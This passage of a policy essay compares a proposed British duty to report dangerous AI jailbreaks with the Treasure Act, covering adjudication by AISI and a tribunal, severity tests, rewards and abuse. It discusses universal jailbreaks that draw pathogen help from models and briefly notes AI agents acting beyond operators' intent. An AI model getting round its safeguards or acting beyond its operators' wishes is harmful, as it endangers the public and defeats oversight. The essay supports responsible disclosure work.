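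The US Supreme Court has made a similar distinction. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), it held that the government could not punish a gambler for failing to register when gambling was a crime almost everywhere. In *California v. Byers* (1971), it upheld a law requiring drivers to stop after an accident and give their names, partly because the law applied to drivers in general, most of whom had done nothing criminal.

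Finders fall somewhere between the motorists and the gamblers. Testing a model is usually lawful, but a duty aimed at people who get past safeguards applies mainly to those who have broken somebody's rules. Finders would also have to give a full account of what they did, which is much more than a name. The objection is therefore serious, and the best reply is to remove the risk that reporting would incriminate the finder.

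> (9) No prosecutor may use the person's report, or evidence that it leads to, against them for the testing that produced the discovery.

Parliament did something similar after the *Saunders* case, when it restricted prosecutors' use of compelled answers under a range of company and financial laws. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours so that developers report early and candidly, and the case for protecting two unpaid outsiders is at least as strong. The protection would not cover selling the jailbreak or using the model's answers to make something.

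The Treasure Act has no equivalent. A detectorist who finds a hoard while trespassing must still report it, and the report shows where he was.

A British statute could not bind American prosecutors, and all three developers in the invented case are American. The office could reduce the risk of an American prosecution by accepting the first notice from a lawyer who withholds the finder's name, but some risk would remain because the developers would eventually need details that might let them identify the finder's accounts.

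### Would it restrict free speech?

The draft requires finders to report to the office and restricts what they can tell anyone else. Researchers have good reason to dislike the restriction, because publishing earns them credit, lets others check their work, and puts pressure on companies that ignore them.

UK law allows restrictions on free expression that are necessary and proportionate for purposes such as public safety. Requiring finders to keep a working biological jailbreak private for 90 days would probably qualify. American courts are much more suspicious of laws that forbid publication in advance, so Congress would find this requirement harder to copy than the duty to report.

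The best defence of the restriction is that it covers very little. Finders could announce that they had found a universal jailbreak, name the developer and criticise its response, as long as they did not share a working copy. Anthropic's bug bounty rules are stricter, since they require finders to keep even the existence of a vulnerability secret. An announcement might encourage other people to look for the same jailbreak, but OpenAI's $50,000 prize already does that.

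A jailbreak that a developer never manages to fix is a harder case, because a court might extend the restriction repeatedly and the researchers could wait years to publish their method. Under the draft, the office must at least go to court and justify each extension, whereas a company relying on a contract can just withhold permission.

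## Who could decide whether a discovery is dangerous?

A duty to report would produce many claims that a model could help someone cause grave harm. Some of these claims would be wrong, and developers would deny some that were right. Somebody would have to decide whether a claim was right before the law could require the developer to act or entitle the finder to a reward.

Under the Treasure Act, a coroner decides whether a find is treasure. The coroner may know very little about such objects and relies on an expert report. In England, a Finds Liaison Officer writes the report and a curator at the British Museum normally checks it, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guide for coroners. If the experts think an object is clearly not treasure, the coroner tells the finder so and takes no further action.

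The coroner is useful because he or she has no stake in the find. An expert may work for a museum that wants to acquire the object, and the finder and landowner may be hoping for money. The coroner applies a definition that anyone can read in the Act. Someone who thinks the coroner got it wrong can apply for judicial review, in which a judge considers whether the coroner understood the law, followed a fair procedure and reached a reasonable decision, but does not assess the find afresh.

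In a bug bounty, the developer judges flaws in its own product. Accepting that a flaw is serious may commit the company to an expensive fix and difficult discussions with regulators. The company also decides which flaws qualify. Google's AI bounty, for example, excludes jailbreaks and directs people to report them through tools inside its products, according to OffSeq's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

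Finders can also be biased, because a bounty may pay them more for a more serious vulnerability. The bounty for curl, a free program that phones, cars and televisions use to move data across the internet, paid $500 for a minor vulnerability and up to $10,000 for a critical one. LWN reported that curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, called the top prize a pipe dream and told an audience "that's why every report is labeled critical".

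Software security has a partial remedy for disputes between finders and developers. Confirmed vulnerabilities get an entry in a public catalogue called CVE. Stenberg says the curl team discussed dismissing all minor vulnerabilities, but CVE has an appeals process, and if curl refused to list a real one, someone else would list it. Jailbreaks don't usually get CVE entries, so a finder whose report a developer rejects has no similar way to appeal.

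### The candidates

| Candidate | Independence from developers | Expertise | Access to models | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK court or tribunal | High | Low, unless experts sit on it | None of its own | Whatever Parliament gives it |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fairly high, but it needs their goodwill | High | Often before release, by agreement | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Fairly high, but its department also promotes American industry | High | By agreement | None |
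| EU AI Office | High | Its own staff and a panel of scientists | Can demand it | Strong, within the EU |
| CERT Coordination Center | High | High in software, low in biology | The same as the public's | None |
| Private evaluators | Varies | High in their specialities | By agreement | None |

AISI, a government research body, is the obvious candidate to judge discoveries under a British law. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

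AISI cannot compel any company to share a model. In October Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks in talks with developers and the US government to keep AISI's early access to the most powerful models. AISI would be in an uncomfortable position if it also had to rule against the companies it relies on for that access. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the company and the public body disagree about safety.

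AISI might have to judge its own work. Narayan's earlier statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), listed AISI alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as having reported incidents in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended.

The government may soon have more power over developers. In October it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine such a broad power, and that regulation already slows British access to new models. She cites GovAI research in which developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Both are fair objections to a general power to inspect, but a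 power to test a model after an outsider has reported a problem would do less damage, because the model would usually be on sale already.

The EU AI Office already has such powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. This is the nearest thing in current law to expert evidence before a coroner. However, the two researchers in the invented case could not send an alert themselves, and the Commission has no authority over what developers do in Britain. The Commission would also both investigate and decide each case, although companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

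CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has no comparable powers. In June 2025 the department renamed it and told it to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. The department also told it to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments, so British ministers could not realistically ask it to decide whether an American company had broken a British law.

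The CERT Coordination Center has no commercial interest in AI models and has a long record of getting rival companies to cooperate. In April 2025 it published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots, so it accepts this kind of report. But it can't make a developer respond. Its specialists are also software experts, so they could confirm that the researchers' jailbreak worked but couldn't judge the quality of the answers about pathogens.

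Private evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, have some of the best testers in the field. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access. Other evaluators sell their services to developers. These ties to developers make private evaluators poorly suited to decide whether a discovery is dangerous, but they could still give expert evidence.

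That leaves a court or tribunal, which would be independent and could have whatever powers Parliament chose. Its weakness is a lack of technical expertise, but British tribunals often include members who aren't lawyers. A doctor sits on the tribunal that reviews the detention of psychiatric patients, and a biologist could sit on this one. British courts also have procedures for secret evidence. In some national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer represents a person who is not allowed to see the evidence against them. A jailbreak case should be simpler because the finder and the developer would both already know the secret, so the tribunal would mainly need to keep the public out.

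The best arrangement for Britain would divide the work as the Treasure Act does. AISI would test the discovery and write the expert report, and a small tribunal would rule on any case that the finder or developer disputed. AISI would have less to fear from the companies because the tribunal would make the unwelcome decisions. AISI would still need a legal right to test the model, because a developer could otherwise prevent a ruling against it by withdrawing access.

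### Gold content or significance?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, the first being that it lacks definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. The committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts. Elected politicians should set the standard, which a tribunal can then apply.

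AI law already uses the amount of computing that went into training a model as a threshold, much as the Treasure Act uses gold content. California sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses a systemic risk. These figures are easy to check and useful for deciding which developers a law should cover. They don't help decide whether a particular discovery is dangerous, because the same large model can have both trivial and very dangerous jailbreaks.

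Developers use their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give meaningful help to novices trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's policy that year had a similar threshold, for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use such weapons. Like "exceptional insight" in the Treasure Act's newest class, "meaningful" and "significantly" call for judgement, and each company makes that judgement about its own model.

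Developers and legislators also define disaster differently. OpenAI's framework covered thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's threshold is far lower, at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A discovery could easily meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System was meant to settle how serious a software vulnerability is by turning answers to a fixed set of questions into a score out of ten. The curl team doesn't use it. Stenberg says they sort vulnerabilities into four levels, from low to critical, using some basic guidelines and often looking back at how they judged recent cases. Courts also rely on earlier decisions when they judge new cases. A tribunal for AI discoveries would have no past cases at first, so its early rulings would be hard to predict.

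A test could combine a fixed rule with a judgement, as the Treasure Act has done since 2023:

> A discovery is dangerous if it concerns a listed kind of grave harm and either:
> (a) it repeatedly defeats a developer's safeguards against that harm; or
> (b) it shows that a model gives substantially more help in causing that harm than people could get without AI.

Rule (a) relies on a decision the developer has already made. A company that trains its model to refuse certain questions about pathogens evidently thinks the answers might be dangerous. If someone defeats those safeguards, AISI can confirm it by testing, and nobody has to prove that the answers would work in a laboratory. The rule will catch some harmless discoveries, since safeguards often block innocent questions. That seems acceptable if the main consequence is that the developer has to repair its safeguards.

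Rule (b) covers capabilities, and developers that have no safeguards to defeat. Without it, a company could avoid the law by never admitting that its model needed protection.

| Discovery | Does it defeat safeguards? | Does the model add much help? | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two researchers' universal jailbreak | Yes, on three companies' models | Unknown until biologists read the answers | Dangerous under (a) |
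| A trick that gets a model to write insulting limericks | Yes, but not against a listed harm | No | Not dangerous |
| A model's ability to explain how a disease spreads, as textbooks do | No | No | Not dangerous |

The researchers would therefore get a quick ruling on their jailbreak. Deciding whether they had also found an unreported dangerous capability would take longer, and the developer that had published reassuring test results would probably dispute that they had.

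The words "without AI" in rule (b) also matter. After the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic argued that the model had revealed little because weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. That argument is reasonable for one incident but would make a poor general rule. If AISI compared each new model only with the one before, no single step might look substantial, even if the models together had made an attack far easier. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoided this problem by comparing models with the tools available in 2021. With a fixed baseline, however, many models that anyone can download might eventually count as dangerous, and a ruling could do little about those.

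### Checking that it works

In September 2026 someone at Anthropic reported a serious vulnerability in curl. The security team confirmed it within hours, according to Stenberg, who praised the finder for supplying a complete package that reproduced the problem. He advises everyone to include one, because otherwise the people receiving the report have to build it themselves. Google now also prefers short reports that contain only a means of reproducing the bug and whatever else its staff need to check it, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

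Finders can't hand over a frontier model, which usually runs on its developer's computers and may change overnight. If the researchers reported their jailbreak on Thursday and AISI couldn't reproduce it on Friday, the jailbreak might never have worked, or the developer might have changed a filter in between. The law should therefore make a developer preserve the version the finder used, including its filters and settings, as soon as AISI notifies it of a report.

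AISI would also have to test the product that the public uses. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain that testers focus too narrowly on the model and neglect the larger system around it. A jailbreak might persuade the model to answer while a separate filter stops the answer from reaching the user. If another company builds the same model into its own product without the filter, the answer could get through. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta also found no consensus on how to assess the results of such tests, so AISI would have to publish its own method.

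Testing can also miss a jailbreak by chance. Suppose a jailbreak works one time in ten. If a tester makes ten independent attempts, there is a 35% chance that all of them will fail. With 30 attempts, that chance falls to about 4%. An attacker can keep trying, so a jailbreak that usually fails may still be dangerous. AISI should report how many attempts it made and how many worked, and leave the tribunal to decide whether that was enough.

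Proving what a model adds to the information already available is much harder. The most direct method is to give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. OpenAI published such an experiment in January 2024, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Participants planned the steps needed to create a biological threat, and judges marked their answers out of ten. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 is now very old, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The experiment still shows how much effort such tests can take, because testing one model with 100 people gave an unclear answer.

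AISI couldn't repeat this experiment for every report. For most claims under rule (b), it would have to ask several biologists to read the model's answers and judge independently whether a novice could have found the same help in published sources. The biologists might well disagree. A full experiment would make sense only when a major decision depended on the result, such as whether a model should stay on the market.

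### Sorting the reports

The curl bounty ran from April 2019 to January 2026 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg considers it a success for most of that time. Then people began sending unchecked, AI-written reports. His team asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but LWN says this worked for only three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day.

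Ending the bounty reduced the number of reports, but only briefly:

| Period | Reports compared with 2024 | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | The same in 2024 | Over 15% |
| 2025 | About double | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026, with no bounty | Four to five times | About 15–16% |

By May 2026, Stenberg was receiving more than one report a day. Nearly all showed signs of AI, but most were detailed and competent. Better AI tools probably explain the improvement, though the end of the bounty may also have driven away people who were only after money. A rule against AI-written reports would have made sense in 2025, but a year later it would have excluded many competent reports. The figures for 2026 come from Stenberg and from daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarises another of his posts.

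Accurate reports can still waste time. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the reports described real bugs that had no effect on security. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports a higher proportion. Of 45 findings from an AI scanner, the team classed 36 as ordinary bugs and accepted five as vulnerabilities. Three were not bugs, and the last was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

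Larger organisations have struggled as well. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says submissions to Bugcrowd, the platform OpenAI uses, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or poor. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software. It said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). An office that receives reports under a legal duty could not stop accepting them, because finders would break the law by not reporting.

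The treasure system is already short of staff with about four finds a day. General-purpose AI has billions of users, so the office would have to be ready for many more reports. It could require each finder to explain the danger in a few sentences and include the exact conversation in the secure report. Software could then rerun the conversation many times on the preserved model before a specialist looked at the report. Charging for reports would deter some timewasters, but it would be unfair to make people pay to obey the law. Stenberg rejected a fee for curl partly because it would put off some people with real discoveries.

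Even after that, most reports would concern minor flaws. The curl team could quickly rate over 90% of submissions as less than high severity, and since 26 October it has asked people to post these publicly, where anyone can help assess them or object to the rating. The office could instead send its minor reports straight to the developers, but it would have to stay alert for serious ones. By May 2026 curl had gone two and a half years without publishing a high-severity vulnerability, and the serious one arrived in September.

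### How long should a ruling take?

A museum usually needs 12 to 18 months to acquire treasure, which would be far too long for an AI discovery. By then, a jailbreak could have spread around the world and stopped working.

AISI could give a provisional ruling within three days of receiving a conversation that it can rerun. This is realistic under rule (a) because the testers would only have to establish that the jailbreak defeated the safeguards. The developer would then have to start on a fix immediately, even if it intended to appeal. If nobody objected within two weeks, the ruling would become final without a hearing, much as coroners decide uncontested cases on the documents. The tribunal could aim to decide contested cases within 30 days, with more time for disputes under rule (b).

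A quick ruling will sometimes be wrong, so it should not be enough to take a model off the market. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of restrictions imposed over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. An order to withdraw a model should require a hearing before the tribunal, which could sit overnight if AISI thought an attack was likely.

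## Who would pay the reward, and how much?

When a museum acquires treasure, it normally pays what the find would have fetched at auction. Experts can estimate that price because old coins and brooches are often sold. Nobody can lawfully auction a way to get a model's help with pathogens, so a treasure law for AI would need another way to set the reward. It would also need another source of money, since museums already struggle to pay for hoards.

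### What a hoard would fetch

Under DCMS's code, the Treasure Valuation Committee estimates a find's hammer price, meaning the winning bid at an auction between a willing buyer and a willing seller. The committee starts with a valuation from a dealer in antiquities or coins, though the museum, the finder and the landowner can pay for their own valuations. Anyone who disagrees with the committee's recommendation has 28 days to send new evidence, and the committee reviews a case no more than twice.

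The members value the object as it was when it was found. An auction house would probably sell it clean, so they consider its price after cleaning and subtract the cost of the work. A finder who reports a hoard years late does not benefit from any rise in prices in the meantime.

The committee usually recommends a value within the dealer's range. *The Treasure process* (2024), a presentation for a meeting with detectorists, analyses 518 of the committee's recommendations. About 66% fell within the range, 21% were above it and 13% were below.

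Few people challenge the committee's recommendations. Of the 370 cases it saw in 2022, 19 had come back because somebody disputed an earlier recommendation, according to DCMS's *Treasure Act 1996 Annual Report 2022* (2025). The department infers that most people are satisfied, which may be right, but most finds are also worth too little to argue about. Among the 118 finds from 2022 that had agreed valuations by August 2024, the average was just under £1,200 and the median was £250.

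### Why a jailbreak has no auction price

The committee can compare a find with the prices of real sales. Tom Licence, a history professor and hobby metal detectorist, found 18 Iron Age gold coins in Suffolk. No museum wanted them, so he put most up for auction in March 2026. The estimate was £20,000 to £26,000 (Pitts, *How a set of gold coins divided British archaeologists*).

The potential buyers of a jailbreak are people who want to use it and developers who want to stop it working. The finder's duty drafted earlier would make it a crime to sell to anyone who wants to use it. What those buyers offered would be a bad guide to the public reward anyway, because the reward would then rise and fall with demand from criminals.

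The developers wouldn't produce a fair price either. Each is the only lawful buyer of a flaw in its own model, so it can set the price without competing bids. The developer also can't judge what the flaw is worth until the finder reveals it, and by then it no longer needs to buy the information. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem with selling information in 1962.

Software vulnerabilities do have a market of sorts, in which brokers buy ways of breaking into phones and sell them to governments. In 2019 one broker, Zerodium, advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner doing anything. That price reflected the method's value to spies, which has little to do with how much the public would gain from fixing the flaw.

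### Four other ways to set the amount

A panel of experts could set **fixed tiers**, with a published reward for each level of severity, as many bug bounties do. It might offer £5,000 for a narrow jailbreak that defeats safeguards against a listed harm, £50,000 for a universal jailbreak of one company's models, and £100,000 for either a universal jailbreak that works on several companies' models or a previously unreported dangerous capability. These figures are invented, but OpenAI already offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, so a public reward much below that would look low.

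Finders would know roughly how much to expect, and the panel would only have to assign each discovery to a tier. The amounts would be partly arbitrary, and finders would argue hard about cases near a boundary, where a small difference in severity could change the reward by £45,000.

**Cost of discovery.** The panel could pay for the finder's time and expenses. If the two researchers in the invented case had spent 40 hours between them on their jailbreak, they would receive £2,000 at £50 an hour. This would be unfair to people who search and find nothing. At the same rate, the 3,000 hours that people spent failing to beat Anthropic's first filter were worth £150,000, but none of those people would have had a discovery to claim for. Paying by the hour would also reward slow work and encourage people to exaggerate their hours.

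In principle, the reward should depend on how much harm the report prevented. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people and the government values each life at £2 million, for a total loss of £2 billion. If the report reduced the chance of an attack by one in a million, it averted £2,000 of expected harm. If it reduced the chance by one in a thousand, it averted £2 million. A panel could not tell which of these was closer to the truth, but it could still use rough estimates of harm to decide how far apart the reward tiers should be.

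**The reward could be a share of penalties.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. It normally starts from 30% when it expects the award to be no more than $5 million and the whistleblower has done nothing wrong. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) says it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year.

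Rewards on this scale would get researchers' attention, but they depend heavily on which cases finish. The SEC awarded $600 million in 2023 and $255 million in 2024, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. Wang (2026) reports in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* that the SEC had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people in the 2026 financial year by August. Even a very useful informant can receive nothing. In one case the SEC credited a whistleblower with explaining complicated transactions, identifying witnesses and saving its staff a lot of time, but it had collected no money from which to calculate an award.

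The bigger problem for AI is that a company's model can have a dangerous flaw without the company breaking any law. If all three developers had broken no law, the two researchers would get nothing, however serious the jailbreak was.

| Basis | What the two researchers would share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tiers | £100,000 | The amounts are partly arbitrary |
| Cost of discovery | £2,000 | Unsuccessful searches earn nothing |
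| Harm averted | Perhaps £2,000, perhaps £2 million | Nobody can measure it |
| Share of penalties | Nothing, unless a developer broke the law | It depends on wrongdoing, not danger |

Fixed tiers are the most practical of the four options. A finder who exposes a developer that has unlawfully hidden a danger could also receive a share of the penalties as a bonus. For example, 10% to 30% of Illinois's maximum penalty for a first failure to report would be $100,000 to $300,000.

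### Why museums are a poor model for paying

A museum that wants a find has to raise the reward itself. The British Museum needed £3.5 million for the Tudor Heart, a gold pendant associated with the marriage of Henry VIII and Katherine of Aragon. The National Heritage Memorial Fund provided half, according to the Museums Association's *British Museum raises £3.5m to acquire Tudor Heart pendant* (2026), and the museum ran an emergency appeal for the rest.

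The Chew Valley Hoard cost even more, at £4.3 million. The South West Heritage Trust's *Chew Valley Hoard* lists a lottery grant of £4,420,527 for the acquisition and a related public project, and £150,000 from the charity Art Fund. ITV News' *Chew Valley Hoard of Norman coins bought for millions becomes UK's highest-value* (2024) reports that the finders waited five years for around £300,000 each. One called the wait frustrating but said it was "still winning the lottery".

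Detectorists and landowners received almost £4.5 million in 2024–25 for treasure and other archaeological finds. The Museums Association reports that the archaeologist Tess Machling obtained the figure through freedom of information requests. The Chew Valley finders were paid in autumn 2024, so their hoard probably accounts for nearly all of the total. Such costs are hard to plan for because a museum service can go years without a major find and then need millions.

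Rewards are only part of the cost. Pitts reports that the wider system, which includes curators, liaison officers and courts, costs a confirmed £8.7 million a year, and that Machling puts the true figure at £10 million or more. Machling thinks detectorists should contribute, perhaps by paying for a licence, and points out that the money museums raise for treasure would pay for a lot of curators. Angie Bolton, the Oxfordshire curator, is more positive, and says a recent public appeal for an Iron Age hoard brought local people together and gave them a sense of ownership. A similar appeal for a jailbreak would be unlikely to succeed, because donors would not be allowed to see what they were paying for.

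Museums can also decide they can't afford a find. The museums that had hoped to acquire a medieval gold ring from North Yorkshire withdrew once its £18,000 valuation became final. The Crown then disclaims the find, and it can be sold. A public body that was short of money could hardly disclaim a working jailbreak and leave the researchers free to sell it.

### What salvage law does differently

Under maritime law, the person who benefits most directly pays the reward. Someone who rescues a ship or its cargo, known as a salvor, can claim it from the owner. According to DCMS's code, the Crown pays if nobody can identify the owner of a wreck.

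The International Convention on Salvage, which has the force of law in the UK, sets out how to calculate a salvor's reward. Courts consider the value of what the salvor saved, the danger it was in, and the salvor's skill, speed and expenses. The reward can't exceed the value saved. If there are several owners, each pays in proportion to the value of what they got back.

A developer is in much the same position as the shipowner. It learns about a flaw that might have led to a disaster, a scandal or the withdrawal of its product, and it gets the chance to fix it. Making the developer pay seems fairer than asking taxpayers or donors to.

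However, fixing a biological jailbreak would mostly benefit the public, whereas salvors traditionally earned a reward only for saving property. This discouraged them from helping a leaking oil tanker that was likely to sink anyway. The convention therefore lets them recover their expenses, and sometimes up to double that amount, from the shipowner for limiting environmental damage, even if they save no property. This is a useful precedent for charging a developer for a report that mainly protects other people.

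Under salvage law, a salvor who ignores an owner's express and reasonable refusal of help gets no reward. A law on AI discoveries would have to drop this rule, because every AI company's terms of use could count as such a refusal.

A fund could pay the rewards and recover the money through a levy on developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse would have a similar fund, and the SEC pays whistleblowers from a fund that is financed by penalties and held about $319 million at the end of September 2025. Finders would not have to wait for three companies to agree on how much each owed. The fund could also cover discoveries in models whose developers had gone out of business.

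The cost should be manageable. If the fund paid ten rewards of £100,000, twenty of £50,000 and a hundred of £5,000 in a year, it would spend £2.5 million, well below the cost of the Chew Valley Hoard. Some finders may not want the money. According to DCMS, at least one person gave up a reward in 64 of the 2022 cases in which museums were acquiring treasure, or about 15% of them.

### Should the developer get half?

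Before the Treasure Act, landowners got no share of the reward. A finder who reported the find promptly and properly received its full estimated market value, as Norman Lamont, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, explained in Hansard's *Treasure Trove*. Landowners now normally get half. The best practical argument for paying them is that it gives them a reason to let detectorists onto their land and to make sure the detectorists report what they find.

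The whole reward should go to the finders. If the developer took the landowner's place, it would get half the reward for a flaw in its own product, and it would get more for a more dangerous flaw. If developers also paid for the rewards, half the money would go back to them. The law could better encourage developers to welcome outside testers by, for example, charging a lower levy to companies that offer a safe harbour and fix flaws promptly.

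If two finders do equal work to recover a £100,000 hoard from one owner's land, the landowner gets £50,000 and each finder gets £25,000. If one finder deliberately held back part of the hoard for a month, the committee might recommend halving his share, a reduction called abatement. The museum can keep the £12,500 he loses, or the money can go to the landowner if the committee thinks the finder's conduct put the landowner at a disadvantage.

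| Case | Landowner | First finder | Second finder | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoard, no abatement | £50,000 | £25,000 | £25,000 | Museum: £100,000 |
| Hoard, museum keeps the balance | £50,000 | £25,000 | £12,500 | Museum: £87,500 |
| Hoard, landowner gets the balance | £62,500 | £25,000 | £12,500 | Museum: £100,000 |
| Jailbreak of three companies' models | None | £50,000 | £50,000 | Developers: £50,000, £30,000 and £20,000 |

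In the last case, the fund pays the two researchers £100,000 and then charges the three developers in proportion to their UK sales, which are in the ratio 5:3:2. The researchers share the money equally, but the panel could divide it differently if one had done most of the work. The DCMS code allows the same for treasure.

If one researcher had passed the jailbreak to friends, the panel might halve his £50,000. The withheld £25,000 should stay in the fund, because refunding it to the developers would give them a reason to look for misconduct by anyone who reported a flaw.

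### Rules worth copying

The Treasure Act code has had to deal with many awkward finders, and several of its rules would be useful for AI.

Under the Treasure Act, coins scattered across a field can count as the "same find" if someone originally left them together, even if different people dig them up in different years. The rule mainly helps a coroner decide what the law covers, but a similar rule for AI could stop a finder from claiming fifty rewards for fifty rewordings of one jailbreak. Rewording a jailbreak may be easy, and every version might look new. The panel should pay one reward if all the versions exploit the same weakness. The number of companies affected would change the reward's tier but not the number of rewards.

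A developer might block one version with a narrow filter and leave the others working. Someone who shows that the fix has failed has told the developer something new and should get a further payment. The code has a sensible rule for later finds from the same hoard. Their valuation can take the earlier discovery into account, but the committee can't change the first valuation.

The most useful rule for AI may be the one for finders who stop digging. A detectorist who uncovers the top of a hoard and calls in archaeologists normally remains eligible for a reward for everything in it. In an Anglo-Saxon grave, that includes the other objects in the grave, but not what the archaeologists find in the next one. According to DCMS, detectorists came across nine undisturbed groups of objects in 2022 and got archaeological help with seven (78%), compared with 35% of cases the year before. These numbers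 are too small to establish a trend, but they show that many people will stop if asked.

Without such a rule, the two researchers would have a strong incentive to keep questioning the model about pathogens until they could prove that its answers were dangerous, which would leave them with material that nobody should have. It would be much better for them to stop after a few alarming answers and let biologists at AISI finish the investigation. If the biologists confirmed a dangerous capability, the researchers should be paid as if they had proved it themselves. They should get nothing for an unrelated flaw that AISI noticed while checking.

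Archaeologists get no reward for treasure from a planned excavation. For AI, the same rule would exclude AISI's testers, a developer's staff and any contractor whom either pays to test the model, because they would already have been paid to look. Licence's case suggests that someone who works for an AI company but independently tests a rival's models at weekends should be eligible, provided that the discovery does not rely on the employer's secrets. Some archaeologists disliked seeing a fellow of the Society of Antiquaries sell antiquities, but Licence found the coins in his spare time, and Pitts says that he would have received a reward if a museum had wanted them.

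Under the DCMS code, a finder who was trespassing may lose some or all of the reward, and anyone who claims to have strayed onto the land by accident has to be convincing. If breaking a company's terms of use counted as trespass, almost nobody who found a jailbreak would be paid. An AI version of this rule should apply only to people who break into a developer's systems, use stolen accounts or look at other users' data.

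Other grounds for abatement, such as reporting late, giving a false account of the discovery or handing in only part of the find, would need little change. For AI, handing in only part would mean keeping back a version that still works. The Treasure Valuation Committee describes abatement as relatively unusual, and it happened in only 28 cases between 2007 and the 2022 annual report. The SEC seems more willing to reduce awards. In 2025 it reduced eight because the whistleblower had delayed unreasonably and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

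### How people could cheat

A finder might delay reporting a discovery in the hope of a larger reward. A narrow jailbreak worth £5,000 today could be worth £50,000 when the company releases a more capable model. The treasure system values a find as of the day of discovery, and the AI panel should do the same for anyone who reports late. A finder who reported on time could receive a second payment if the developer left the flaw unrepaired and it became more dangerous.

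Insiders could also cheat. A developer's employee might know about an unfixed flaw, or create one, and pass it to a friend who would report it and share the reward. The Treasure Act code lets the minister refuse a reward on reasonable grounds to believe that a find came from somewhere other than the place the finder named. For AI, finders should have to explain how they made the discovery and declare any connection with the developer, and the fund should be able to reclaim the money if they lied.

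A developer might try to save money by offering a finder £20,000 to describe a universal jailbreak as a narrow one. This wouldn't work if AISI tested each discovery itself instead of relying on the finder's description. Finders could still accept an ordinary bounty from the developer, but the panel should deduct it from the public reward so that finders aren't paid twice for the same work.

The crudest tactic is to send a huge number of claims and hope one succeeds. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in its 2025 financial year, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. The SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people that year. An AI fund could bar such people from rewards, but the office would still have to read their reports, because one of the reports might eventually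 be right.

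## Would finders report?

The two researchers in the invented case could report their jailbreak to the office, tell only the developers, publish it, sell it or say nothing. A detectorist who finds a hoard has much the same choices, with the landowner in place of the developers.

Many people would report because they think it is right. A law has more influence over the other costs and benefits, which a finder could add up for each option:

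> Value = (payment × chance of receiving it, reduced for delay) + credit − effort − legal risk − (penalty × chance of detection)

Legal risk is the harm a finder could face over how they made the discovery, such as a lawsuit or a closed account, multiplied by its probability. The penalty applies to finders who sell the discovery or fail to report it. The figures in the next two examples are invented.

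### The detectorist's choice

A metal detectorist searching with permission finds a hoard worth £100,000. If she reports it, she has a 90% chance of receiving half its value, and she discounts that reward by a tenth because she may wait two years for it. A crooked dealer would pay £60,000 for the whole hoard. She thinks the police would have a 30% chance of discovering the sale, in which case prison and repayment would cost her the equivalent of £200,000.

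| Option | Expected payment | Credit | Effort and legal risk | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the coroner | £40,500 | £1,000 | −£500 | £0 | £41,000 |
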